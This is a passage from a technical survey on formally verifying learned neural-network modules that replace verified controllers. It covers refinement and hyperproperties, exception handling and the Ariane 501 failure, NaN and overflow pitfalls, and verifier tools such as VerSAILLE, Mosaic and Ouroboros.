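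### How a permitted output can reveal a secret

Suppose a system stores a secret bit, and its specification allows it to output either 0 or 1. Someone who sees a 0 learns nothing, because 0 was possible whatever the secret was. Now suppose a new version always outputs the secret bit. The specification allows every run of the new version, but anyone who sees the output learns the secret. Clarkson and Schneider give almost the same example.

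Refinement fails here because secrecy depends on the whole set of possible runs rather than on any single run. For example, whether an output of 0 is harmless depends on which other runs are possible. Clarkson and Schneider call such a property a hyperproperty and define it formally as a set of sets of traces. Trace inclusion preserves a hyperproperty exactly when the hyperproperty is subset-closed, meaning that if a set of traces satisfies it, every subset does too.

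Some definitions of secrecy are subset-closed and others are not. Generalized noninterference requires that for any two traces there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. A refinement may delete the third trace and so break the property. Observational determinism requires that if two runs look the same to an outsider at the start, they continue to look the same. Deleting traces leaves fewer pairs to compare, so refinement preserves this property.

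A specification that allows an outsider to see either 0 or 1 already violates observational determinism, so refinement has no guarantee to preserve. Someone has to prove the property directly for the new component. One way is to run two copies with the same public inputs and possibly different secrets, and prove that their public outputs always agree. This turns a claim about pairs of runs into an ordinary invariant of the two-copy system. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends the approach to a larger class of properties that includes generalized noninterference, using existing tools for TLA, a logic for specifying concurrent systems.

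A network settles every choice that a control envelope leaves open, using whatever inputs it has. Suppose the toy car's network also reads whether the car is carrying cash, and returns −5p if it is and −4p if it isn't. Both velocities are inside the envelope, and the car never hits the wall, but anyone watching it approach can tell whether it is carrying cash. The obvious fix is to withhold that input, although other inputs may be correlated with it. If the network needs the input for another reason, the engineer has to prove separately that the car's visible behaviour doesn't depend on that input.

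### Liveness, timing, fairness and averages

Clarkson and Schneider's example of liveness is guaranteed service, meaning that every request eventually gets a response. This is a trace property, so trace inclusion preserves it as long as the traces are complete runs and the old specification required it. Specifications often omit such requirements. Lamport and Schneider explain that a state machine's transition rule lists the steps that may occur but doesn't require any of them to occur. They describe a clock whose rule advances the minutes and hours correctly. A clock that stops forever at 12:07 never breaks this rule. Ruling it out takes an added requirement that a run may not end while another step is possible.

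Prebet and Platzer (2026) show in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* that results about what always holds carry over from the larger set of behaviours to the smaller one, while results about what can happen carry over from the smaller to the larger. For example, the toy envelope allows the car to get within a centimetre of the wall. The module v = 0 refines the envelope, but a car that starts a metre away can no longer get there, which is a serious loss if the car charges its battery at the wall.

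Timing guarantees survive refinement when the traces record time and the specification sets a limit for every run. If the model has no clock, two components with very different response times can have identical traces.

In this literature, fairness usually means that a choice that keeps being available is eventually taken. Suppose a scheduler may serve either of two queues, and the proof that both make progress assumes the scheduler is fair. If a network replaces the scheduler and always serves the first queue, it makes only permitted choices, but the second queue waits forever. Refinement rules out this network if the specification requires every complete run to be fair, but not if fairness was only an unstated expectation.

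Whether a guarantee about an average survives refinement depends on whether the average is taken within each run or over all runs. "The mean response time in each run is below 1 second" is a trace property, so it survives. "The mean over all runs is below 1 second" may not survive, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how rare slow runs are. Suppose the old system answers in 0.1 s in most runs and takes 5 s in a few. A new system that keeps only the slow runs refines the old one but has a mean of 5 s. Clarkson and Schneider note that a limit on the maximum response time in each run would be a safety property, so engineers could use that stricter limit instead. The near-collision rates for ACAS Xu are also averages over encounters, and refinement puts no useful bound on them, so engineers have to measure them again for the new module.

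### Refinement proofs with local assumptions

Some replacements are correct only because of what is already known at that point in the program. Prebet and Platzer handle these with the conditional refinement described earlier. To use this refinement inside a larger program, they must also prove that its condition is true whenever execution reaches the replaced part, including on later passes through a loop. Their tool automatically computes what the program may have done before that point.

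One test of local refinement used ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. An existing safety proof used a formula that describes when an advisory will remain safe. The formula quantifies over time, which makes it easy to reason about but too slow to check in an aircraft. A second formula splits the situation into cases and is quick to compute, but it is equivalent to the first only under some initial conditions, such as certain constants being nonnegative. Earlier researchers needed more than 200 proof commands to transfer the safety proof to the quick formula by hand, while local refinement took 16. This is one case study by the people who built the method, but the reduction is large enough that it probably isn't specific to this example.

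Adding a variable can change what a program does even if no other part of the program uses that variable. Suppose an added step checks whether a new variable x is 0, stops the run if it isn't, and then sets x to 1. Inside a loop, this step stops the program on the second pass. Prebet and Platzer have a separate form of refinement for added variables, called ghost refinement, which a learned module with its own counters or memory may need.

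They combine all three forms to deal with timing, again for a car that must stop before a wall. The car is at position x with speed v, and the wall is at m. The car can accelerate at rate A and brake at rate B. If its controller reacts at exactly the right moment, the car may keep accelerating while

x < m − v²/(2B).

A controller that only runs at least every T seconds must stop accelerating earlier, by an additional distance of

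(A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv).

At 10 m/s, with A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the ideal controller must start braking 10 metres before the point m, and the realistic one about 1.4 metres earlier. The proof adds a clock to the ideal model, tightens the test for accelerating, and then replaces the instant reaction with the time limit. The last two changes are valid only locally. For example, they need A, B and T to be positive, and the time limit is safe only because the test was tightened first.

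Prebet and Platzer state that their method, because it relies on refinement, cannot directly prove that a safe system stays safe after a change adds behaviours. Someone would first have to isolate the new behaviours and prove them safe. Most learned modules have this problem if the old proof covers only one specific controller. For example, a proof about v = −5p does not cover v = −8p. The engineer can generalise the old proof to an envelope that contains both controllers, or keep the old proof and show separately that the new behaviour preserves the same invariant. For a network, the envelope is usually better because it will also cover the next version of the network.

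### Properties and senses of refinement

In the table, "no" means that refinement alone does not preserve the property, although a particular replacement may still have it. The trace inclusion column also applies to simulation, and the alternating simulation column applies when the controller from the model is in use.

| Property | Trace inclusion | Failures-divergences | Alternating simulation | Behavioural subtyping |
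|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system never reaches a bad state | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it follows from the stated conditions |
| Inputs that always worked still work | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No deadlock | No | Yes | Yes | Not covered |
| Something eventually happens | If the specification requires it of complete runs | Partly: rules out deadlock and endless internal work | If the controller ensures it on the model | Not covered |
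| A time limit in every run | If traces record time | If events record time | If the model includes time | Not covered |
| A good outcome remains possible | No | No | No | No |
| Observational determinism | Yes | Yes | For what the model records | Not covered |
| Generalized noninterference | No | No | No | No |
| A mean over all runs | No | No | No | No |

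## Crashes, invalid outputs and missed deadlines

People usually compare an old component with a new one by the answers they give. But a learned module can also crash, return an invalid value, refuse, or answer too late. An exception is any outcome other than a valid answer on time.

A component is partially correct if every answer it gives is right, and totally correct if it also always gives an answer. For the toy car, partial correctness means that any velocity the module returns for p > 0 satisfies p + Tv > 0. Total correctness also requires the module to return a velocity for every p > 0. The usual definition of total correctness only requires an answer eventually, so a controller also needs a time limit.

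### How a program that never answers passes the test

In the logic that Prebet and colleagues use, the toy car's envelope is the program

v := \*; ?(p + Tv > 0).

The first part picks any velocity. The second part is a check that a run passes only if the formula is true. No run passes the check in the program ?false, so the set of pairs that represents this program is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so ?false refines every program, including the envelope.

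Suppose ?false replaces the controller in the loop. The loop can run zero times, which leaves the car at its starting position, where p > 0, but it can never complete a round. The model therefore reaches no other state, and the safety property is vacuously true. In the model, the car's motion ends when the controller blocks, but a real car would keep moving at the last velocity its motor received.

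A program that hangs also has no completed runs. Prebet and colleagues translate "while ψ, do α" into repetitions of α followed by a check that ψ is false. If ψ is always true, no run passes that check.

Their highway model shows how blocking can enter a realistic proof. The general controller picks an acceleration and overrides it if it is unsafe, by braking when the car is behind another. The version written for the network only checks the choice and doesn't override it. If the network chooses to accelerate when that is unsafe, the model has no run that describes what happens next. The refinement proof still succeeds, because removing runs never breaks inclusion. The separate requirement that the network satisfy the envelope in every state inside the invariant rules this out. But that requirement treats the network as a mathematical function with a value for every input, and the program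 that computes the function may not return one.

The model also excludes late responses from the controller. Its equations of motion include the restriction t ≤ T, so the modelled car cannot move for more than T seconds before the controller runs again. Someone has to show separately that the real controller meets this limit.

An engineer can test for blocking by using the prover to try to show that "false" holds after every run of the module. No state satisfies "false", so this proof succeeds only if there are no runs. Even a logic built for total correctness may need this test. For example, Sekerinski's *Exceptions for Dependability* defines a statement, stop, that blocks further execution and satisfies every postcondition.

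In other logics, a component that never sends its output can violate its contract. *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, by Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, replaces one controller of a Segway robot with a neural network that has the same two inputs and one output. Its contracts have an extra condition that applies while a component is waiting, and this can require that the component does not refuse to send its output once both inputs have arrived. However, the paper's model of the network always computes an answer, so it does not cover a crash in the real code.

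### Exceptions as part of the contract

Under Liskov and Wing's definition of a subtype, the new method may signal only exceptions that the old method could signal. Otherwise a caller written for the old method might receive an exception it has no code to handle. Liskov and Wing assume that every call ends, either normally or with one of the named exceptions, so this rule does not cover a call that never returns.

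Read literally, the rule can be too strict. In one of their examples, a method removes an element from a bag and requires the bag to be nonempty. A second version also accepts an empty bag, in which case it signals the exception "empty". The rule forbids replacing the first version with the second, although a caller that meets the original requirement would never see the new exception. For a learned module, it seems enough to forbid new exceptions on inputs that the contract allows.

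If the old component was a table lookup that never failed, the code around the network has to turn every failure into a valid answer, or someone has to change the callers to handle failures. These failures include exceptions from the surrounding software, such as an error when the weights file is missing.

Cristian (1984), in *Correct and Robust Programs*, treats exceptions as part of a program's specification and gives a proof system for both correctness and robustness. In his account a statement has one entry and several exits, one of them normal, and each exit has its own conditions. Sekerinski uses a simplified form with two exits:

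{P} S {Q, R}.

If P is true when S starts, then S ends. Q is true if S ends normally, and R is true if it ends with an exception. Setting R to "false" requires a proof that no exception occurs, since no state satisfies "false".

For example, the toy car's old controller sets v := −p/(2T), which is undefined when T = 0. Under Sekerinski's rule, an assignment whose expression is undefined fails and leaves the variable unchanged, so the car would keep its old velocity. With R set to "false", the proof has to show that T is never 0, which follows from the assumption T > 0.

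Sekerinski also proves that the two exits can be verified separately, as long as the statement ends. One tool can therefore prove that the network's valid answers satisfy the contract, while another deals with the exceptions.

### Ariane 501

The standard example of a reused component failing this way comes from the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The rocket broke up 39 seconds after the engine ignition sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The system's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

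1. About 37 seconds into the sequence, the software in the backup unit tried to convert a floating-point number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, and the conversion raised an exception.
2. The specification required the processor to shut down after any exception, so the backup unit stopped.
3. The active unit ran the same software and stopped for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later.
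4. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read it as flight data.
5. The main computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket.

The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and believed that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That belief was correct for the horizontal variable on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the project partners had agreed to leave its trajectory out of the component's specification. The calculation had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5, but the partners had kept it so that the two rockets would share the same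 software.

The component relied on an assumption about its inputs that its specification did not state, and the new system violated it. Lions notes that the supplier could have exposed the failure on the ground by feeding simulated flight signals into the unit. The full-system simulations used software stand-ins for the two units. A team that tests a replacement with a stub in place of the real network would miss the network's own failures in the same way.

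The backup failed because the designers had planned only for random hardware faults, which rarely hit two units at once. Two copies of the same network have a similar problem, because an input that makes one fail will usually make the other fail too.

ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* advises that a sensor should never stop sending its best available data. It also advises reviewing all flight software to identify every implicit assumption about input values and verify the range of every variable. Continuing to send the best available data would probably have saved this flight, because the failed calculation was no longer needed. This advice is less helpful for a network whose only output is the invalid one.

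### How a learned module fails to answer

| Failure | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Not-a-number value | A sensor drops out, and its reading reaches the network as an undefined value | Test inputs and outputs with comparisons that must succeed |
| Overflow | A sum exceeds the largest number the format can hold and becomes infinite | Bound every intermediate value in advance |
| Wrong shape | The network returns three scores where the old table returned five | Compare lengths and types |
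| Output out of range | The network commands 80 m/s from a motor that can reach 20 | Test against a lower and an upper limit |
| Timeout | Another task occupies the processor while the network is running | Run a timer outside the module |
| Refusal or malformed text | A language model returns an apology, or "about five", where the caller expects a number | Accept only text in an exact format |

A length check does not detect scores in the wrong order, so the engineer should also compare the outputs for a few inputs with their known correct scores.

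Not-a-number values, or NaN, need particular care. NaN is a special floating-point value that results from undefined operations such as 0/0 or ∞ − ∞. Comparing it with any number using <, ≤, >, ≥ or = gives "false". Consider two guards for an acceleration a:

- Reject a if a > limit.
- Accept a only if a ≤ limit.

The two guards are equivalent for ordinary numbers. If a is NaN, both comparisons are false, so the first guard lets it through and the second rejects it. The second guard is therefore the right one, but it still accepts −∞, so the code also needs a lower limit. Some compiler settings, such as GCC's -ffast-math, let the compiler assume that NaN never occurs, and it may then turn the second guard into the first.

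NaN can also fail to match any case in code that seems to cover them all. The highway network returns three scores, y₁ for braking, y₂ for idling and y₃ for accelerating. Prebet and colleagues' model brakes if y₁ ≥ y₂ and y₁ ≥ y₃, idles if y₂ > y₁ and y₂ ≥ y₃, and accelerates if y₃ > y₁ and y₃ > y₂. For real numbers, exactly one of these rules always applies. If any score is NaN, no rule applies, and a program that followed the rules literally would keep the previous acceleration.

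Checking only the output can miss an invalid input. For example, C programmers often write max(0, x) as "x if x > 0, otherwise 0". If a missing reading makes x NaN, this expression returns 0, and the network goes on to produce an ordinary number that has nothing to do with the missing reading.

### What one missed deadline does to the car

A missed run affects the toy car in the same way as the rejected input in the earlier example. If the car starts at p = 1 m with v = −5 m/s and the controller misses its run at 0.1 s, the motor holds the old velocity and the car reaches p = 0 at 0.2 s. The car reaches p = 0 at that time from every starting position, because its initial velocity is −5 times its starting position, and holding that velocity for 0.2 s covers the whole distance.

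To tolerate one missed run, the engineer can prove safety for twice the waiting time, which changes the envelope to p + 2Tv > 0. The controller v = −5p just fails this condition, while v = −4p satisfies it but approaches the wall more slowly.

An answer that is only slightly late can also be dangerous. The module v = −8p satisfies the original envelope. Suppose it starts the car at −8 m/s from 1 m, so that the car is at 0.2 m after 0.1 s. The module reads this position and needs 0.02 s to compute its answer of −1.6 m/s. By then the car is at 0.04 m, and at the new velocity it hits the wall 0.025 s later. With a constant delay δ, the contract has to be

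p + δ·v_old + Tv > 0,

where v_old is the velocity that the car holds while the module computes. This matters when a network replaces something faster, as the first ACAS Xu network did. A simple network at least performs the same operations for every input, so its running time varies less than that of an optimisation solver or of a language model, whose answers differ in length.

### What to do when no valid answer comes

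In the table, the car is at 0.5 m, its motor still holds −5 m/s, and the module has just failed.

| Remedy | Effect on the toy car | What someone has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Propagate the exception | Depends on the caller | Some caller handles it and keeps the system safe |
| Return a default, such as v = 0 | The car stops at 0.5 m | The default satisfies the contract in every state where the module can fail |
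| Repeat the last value | The car reaches the wall after 0.1 s | The old answer still satisfies the contract for the new input |
| Hand over to the old controller | The car slows to 2.5 m/s | The old controller meets the contract and can answer in time |

Sekerinski gives a proof rule for hiding an exception from the caller. Suppose the module S either achieves Q or fails in a state where H is true. If the handler always achieves Q from such a state, S and the handler together always achieve Q. For the toy car, Q is p + Tv > 0. The default v = 0 satisfies Q whenever p > 0, because p + T·0 = p.

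A good default is sometimes harder to find. If the highway car is close behind another, idling may cause a crash. Prebet and colleagues' general controller brakes instead, which is safe because the car always keeps enough distance to stop at its guaranteed braking force. A verified fallback extends this idea from a single default action to a full controller.

Propagating an exception only moves the problem to another part of the system. Under Sekerinski's rule for propagation, the handler may make some repairs but must then fail again, leaving a state the caller can handle. This is useful when the caller has more information or options. But the motor still needs a command, so some component in the chain has to turn the exception into one.

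When a language model gives a malformed answer, the natural response is to ask again. Sekerinski's rule for repeated attempts allows a fixed number of tries and requires the program to restore the starting conditions before each one. The program cannot restore the time already used, so if each try takes 0.04 s and the limit is 0.1 s, it has time for two tries and then a default.

Restoring an earlier state has the same weakness. *Exception Handling and Software Fault Tolerance* (Cristian, 1985) discusses default handling based on automatic backward recovery, in which the system returns to a state it saved before the error. This restores a program's variables, but not the position of a car that has moved since the state was saved.

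### Proving that the network's code cannot fail

A system needs no handler for a failure that has been proved impossible. General software verification tools look for errors such as arithmetic overflow and access outside an array, but so far they do poorly on neural network code. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these tools on 912 C programs, which ranged from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program contained a claim about its output, and the researchers already knew whether the claim was true.

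On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11 percent of the programs, a wrong verdict on 3 percent and no verdict on the rest, so roughly one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for the mathematical functions made little difference. Manino and colleagues found that most tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark.

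These results concern claims about outputs, which are harder to prove than the absence of crashes. For a small network that uses max(0, x), simple arithmetic can rule out overflow. Suppose the network has seven layers and at most 50 inputs per neuron, all weights and constants lie between −10 and 10, and the network's inputs lie between −1,000 and 1,000. Each neuron in the first layer sums at most 50 products, each no larger than 10,000 in size, and adds a constant, so its result is at most 500,010 in size. Each further layer multiplies this bound by 500 and adds 10. After seven layers the bound is about 8 × 10²¹, which is far below the usual 32-bit format's limit of about 3.4 × 10³⁸, even with rounding errors.

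Without overflow there are no infinite values, and adding, multiplying or taking the maximum of finite numbers never produces NaN. The network therefore returns finite numbers as long as the code first rejects inputs outside the assumed range. If the layer sizes are fixed, the loop limits and array sizes are constants, so checking the array accesses doesn't require reasoning about the weights.

The same calculation doesn't rule out overflow in the 16-bit half-precision format, whose largest number is 65,504. The bound already exceeds this in the first layer, so the engineer would need a tighter analysis or smaller inputs.

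Networks that divide or use exponentials need extra checks. One example from Manino and colleagues is the activation function x/(|x| + 1), which lies between −1 and 1 for every real number but gives ∞/∞, and so NaN, for an infinite input. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic the exponential of 89 overflows to infinity, so a score of 89 produces NaN. Programmers avoid this by first subtracting the largest score from every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and keeps every exponential at or below 1.

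None of this helps with a language model that runs on another company's servers. The engineer has no code to analyse, and the connection itself can fail, so the timer and the strict format check have to stay.

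## Proving that a network obeys the verified specification

The strongest evidence that a network can replace a verified component is a proof, completed before deployment, that every output of the network lies inside the verified envelope. The system can then use each output without checking it, and the original guarantee holds for as long as the system runs. The proof treats the network as a mathematical function, so engineers have to handle crashes and late outputs separately.

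### How a network verifier works

A network verifier takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a description of the outputs the network must not produce. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the condition but leads to a forbidden output. Unless it runs out of time, it either returns a counterexample or proves that none exists.

A network built from ReLU units can be verified by checking a finite number of cases. Each unit computes max(0, x), so it either passes its input through (on) or returns zero (off). Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and a standard solver can check whether it reaches a forbidden output. But a network with 270 units has 2²⁷⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁸¹, which is too many to check one by one.

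Most verifiers instead compute, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on each unit's value over a region of inputs. A unit whose input is positive throughout the region is always on and needs no further analysis. If the sign can vary, the verifier bounds the unit's output between straight lines. For example, when a unit's input x lies between −1 and 1, its output max(0, x) is never below 0 or above (x + 1)/2. If the resulting bounds on the network's output exclude every forbidden value, the region is safe. Otherwise the verifier splits the region, or treats x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately, and computes tighter bounds for each part. The tool α,β-CROWN, which works this way, took first place in the field's annual competition, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

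### From a proved envelope to a query about the network

A verifier of this kind knows nothing about cars or walls. VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, turns a safety proof about an envelope into a query that the verifier can settle. For the toy car with T = 0.1 s, it works as follows:

1. Start from the proved envelope. In differential dynamic logic, the logic behind KeYmaera X, the safety theorem has the form φ → [(ctrl; plant)\*] ψ. In words: if φ is true at the start, ψ is true after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and the physical system then moves. For the toy car, φ and ψ are both p > 0.
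2. Derive a monitor formula. ModelPlex, an existing method for generating run-time monitors, turns the envelope into a formula about the old values and the new ones, which carry a plus sign. The formula is true only if the envelope allows the change. Here it is p + 0.1v⁺ > 0.
3. Form the query "invariant and not monitor". Here it is p > 0 and p + 0.1v⁺ ≤ 0, where v⁺ is the network's output for p.
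4. Describe the network as a program in the logic. This mirror program picks any v⁺, continues only if v⁺ is the network's output for p, and then sets v to v⁺.
5. Run a network verifier on the query. If a sound verifier finds no solution, the theorem φ → [(mirror; plant)\*] ψ holds, so the system with the network in place has the original guarantee.

The mirror program contains a check, so the safety claim would be vacuously true if that check never passed. Teuber and colleagues rule this out by requiring that, for every input, at least one output passes the check. A network meets this requirement because it is a function and so has an output for every input.

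The theorem is proved by the same induction as in the toy car example. Whenever the controller runs inside the invariant, the network's output satisfies the monitor formula, because the verifier has ruled out every counterexample. The envelope therefore allows that output, so the envelope's proof also covers the next round.

KeYmaera X can prove properties over unlimited time but handles hundreds of network units poorly, while a network verifier cannot analyse motion. VerSAILLE uses each tool for the part it suits. Other tools analyse the network and the physics together by following a set of states through time. Each step overestimates the set a little, and the errors add up. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, notes that this limits such guarantees in practice to seconds at most, which is of little use for a flight of several hours.

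The system may still be safe even if the query has a solution. An invariant usually contains states that the running system never reaches, and the envelope may forbid harmless actions. Suppose the toy network returns 0 whenever p ≥ 0.5 but drives much too fast near the wall. The query then has a solution, but a car that starts at 1 m never moves.

Networks also tend to give sensible outputs only in the range covered by their training data. Teuber and colleagues therefore let the engineer restrict the theorem to a range R by adding a check to the physical model that drops every run that leaves R. The old safety proof still applies to the restricted model, and R becomes part of the invariant. However, the theorem no longer covers a system that leaves R. If R is 0 < p ≤ 100 and the toy network always returns +10 m/s, the network passes the query, but the car drives away from the wall and leaves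 R within ten seconds. Someone has to show separately that the real system stays in the range, or arrange for another controller to take over at its edge.

### Two small networks

The smallest network that can replace the old controller has one ReLU unit:

v = −5·ReLU(p).

For p > 0, the unit is on, so the network matches the old controller and p + 0.1v = 0.5p. The query becomes p > 0 and 0.5p ≤ 0, which has no solution, so the network passes.

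A verifier that bounds p and v separately cannot verify even this network. On the region from 0.5 m to 0.9 m, it calculates that p is at least 0.5 and v at least −4.5, so p + 0.1v is at least 0.05, which is enough for the proof. On any region that reaches down to zero, say 0 < p ≤ b, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.5b. This is negative however small b is, so splitting the region never completes the proof. The linear bounds in α,β-CROWN solve this by carrying the expression v = −5p through the calculation instead of two separate intervals.

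Now give the network a small constant error:

v = −5·ReLU(p) − 0.5.

For p > 0, p + 0.1v is 0.5p − 0.05, which is zero or negative when p ≤ 0.1, so the network fails at every position up to 10 cm from the wall. A verifier might return the counterexample p = 0.05, where the network commands −0.75 m/s and the car would be 2.5 cm past the wall after 0.1 s. The car can reach such positions in operation. If it starts at 1 m, it passes through 0.45, 0.175 and 0.0375 m and is about 3 cm past the wall at the end of the fourth period.

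Even these queries are hard to give to a standard tool, because the condition p + 0.1v > 0 involves both an input and an output, and VNN-LIB, the format most tools read, does not handle such conditions well. One benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe avoids this problem by adding a connection that copies the inputs to the output side, followed by one more linear layer. For the toy car, the extended network would output p + 0.1v directly, and the forbidden outputs would be all values of 0 or less.

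### Conditions that are not linear

The toy car's condition is linear because its controller sets the velocity directly. A real car needs a stopping distance that grows with the square of its speed, and standard verifiers accept only linear conditions. They also expect each query in a fixed layout, with a single list of conditions on the inputs. Mosaic, the other half of the work by Teuber and colleagues, breaks a nonlinear query into pieces that these verifiers accept:

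1. It encloses each nonlinear condition between linear ones. In their cruise-control example, a car closing at speed v needs a distance p of at least v²/(2B), where B is the braking strength. With B = 100 and v between 0 and 100, a distance of 12.5 is always enough for speeds up to 50, and a distance of 50 is enough above that. Mosaic adds such simpler conditions to the query but keeps the exact one for later.
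2. It cuts the input space into regions that do not overlap, each with its own linear query.
3. It runs an ordinary network verifier on each region.
4. It checks every counterexample against the exact condition, since some arise only from the approximation. Around a counterexample, the units' on-off pattern stays the same over a whole region, so the network is linear there. A solver for polynomial arithmetic can then check the entire region, using only as many variables as the network has inputs.

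The second operation greatly reduces the number of cases to check. For one of the aircraft queries below, Mosaic produced about 19,000 cases, while a plain expansion could have produced up to 39 trillion. The exact check at the end makes the method complete for networks built from linear pieces, meaning that it reports a violation within the given ranges exactly when one exists. The worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of units.

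Teuber and colleagues tested cruise-control networks with 128 and 256 ReLU units, and each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds. General-purpose solvers given the larger network as a single formula returned "unknown", ran out of memory or had no answer after 12 hours. The larger network produced unsafe actions for about 3 percent of its inputs, and simulations confirmed that some of these led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues then trained it further, starting about 13 percent of the training runs inside the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, it was safe except at distances below 0.08, in a model where distances went up to 100. They suggest using an emergency brake at those distances.

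They also tried four tools that analyse the network and the physics together. Only one proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for a tenth of a second, starting from 0.009 percent of the states. Mosaic took 124 seconds to certify the retrained network for unlimited time outside the remaining corner. Mosaic's developers ran this comparison themselves, but the gap is too wide for tuning to explain.

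A third experiment shows why verification may be worth the effort even when a network does well in testing. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and the airship flew 30,000 simulated time steps without crashing. Verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulator drew gusts uniformly at random, so it almost never produced the sequences that exposed the fault. The network for the highway car had similarly passed its simulations.

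### Vertical collision avoidance

The hardest test of VerSAILLE and Mosaic was a set of networks for vertical collision avoidance. These networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, choosing among nine advisories, whereas ACAS Xu advises turns. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLU units. The choice depends on the previous advisory, and Teuber and colleagues analysed the eight cases in which that advisory was not "clear of conflict". The envelope and invariant came from a proof by Jeannin and colleagues, who had used differential dynamic logic to determine when each advisory is safe.

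The analysis assumed an intruder in level flight. It covered height differences up to 8,000 ft, vertical speeds up to 100 ft/s and all times from 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near mid-air collision.

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time (hours) | Counterexample regions | Time to first counterexample (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | None | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | None | None |
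| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

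In one of the unsafe cases, the network's advisory changes from a climb at 1,500 ft/min or more to a descent at the same rate. Six seconds later, the two aircraft have a near mid-air collision that a better advisory would have prevented.

Most of the running time went into listing every region where the networks fail. An engineer who only wants to know whether a network passes can stop at the first counterexample, which took about 80 minutes to find in the worst case. The full list is useful for retraining or for deciding where a fallback has to take over. In the "do not climb" case, the linear approximations produced false counterexamples, so the proof would have failed without Mosaic's exact check.

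The two "safe" results have limited scope. Teuber and colleagues left out "clear of conflict" advice, as earlier work had done, so they did not show that the networks are correct when they give no instruction. When the researchers let the intruder climb or descend, even a partial search found counterexamples in both of the cases that had passed. The previous advisory also changes during an encounter, so the whole system would inherit the envelope's guarantee only if the networks passed in every case that can come up, and six of the eight failed.

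### Training until the proof succeeds

An ordinary network will often fail its first verification query, so it makes sense to combine training with verification. *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) does this for components of databases and operating systems. Ouroboros trains a network, runs a verifier on it, adds the counterexamples to the training data with correct labels, and repeats until the network passes. The loop is not guaranteed to end, but any network that passes satisfies the specification on every input.

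One of their examples replaces a database index with a learned one. A database index maps a key to the position of a record in sorted storage. A learned index predicts the position with a network, and the database then searches nearby for the exact place. That search works only if the prediction is at most ε places off. Users may also look up keys that don't exist, and no finite training set covers all of those, so the specification also limits the network's predictions for keys that fall between stored ones. If key 10 is at position 4, key 20 is at position 5 and ε is 2, the network must return a value between 2 and 7 for every key from 10 to 20.

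Ouroboros took 4 hours to produce a verified index for a synthetic database of 145,000 keys. The main alternative, which adds a penalty for violations to the training objective, had not succeeded after 24 hours. Wei and colleagues built verified networks for five applications, with test accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks. Their techniques for learning from the specification made the loop 2.8 times as fast as a plain one on average, and up to 7 times as fast.

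Ouroboros can also verify that an output never falls when an input rises. It computes bounds on the network's slope over a region. If the lower bound is zero or more, the region passes. Otherwise, Ouroboros halves the region and checks each half. Such a proof would rule out the small bumps that could disrupt the binary search on the braking table.

Ouroboros also accepts specifications that hold only with a certain probability. It adds up the volume of the regions it has verified and accepts the network once they make up, say, 95 percent of the input space. That may be reasonable for a data structure that is allowed occasional errors, but it is a poor fit for a safety envelope. The toy network with the constant error fails only for p ≤ 0.1 m. If p ranges up to 100 m, the network is wrong on 0.1 percent of inputs and would meet even a 99 percent specification. Yet the car hits the wall from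 every starting position, because the system keeps steering it into the small region where the network is wrong.

Mitsch proposes using the monitor formula during training as well. A formula such as p + Tv⁺ > 0 can be converted to a numerical margin, p + Tv⁺, which is −0.025 in the counterexample at p = 0.05. If the training reward includes this margin, the network gets feedback on a dangerous choice without having to crash first. Mitsch also considers deriving an envelope from the network when nobody has one yet. A tool that summarises which outputs the network gives in which regions can supply a draft, and a theorem prover then tries to prove the draft safe. The paper sketches a framework and reports no experiments.

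### Joining the network proof to the system proof

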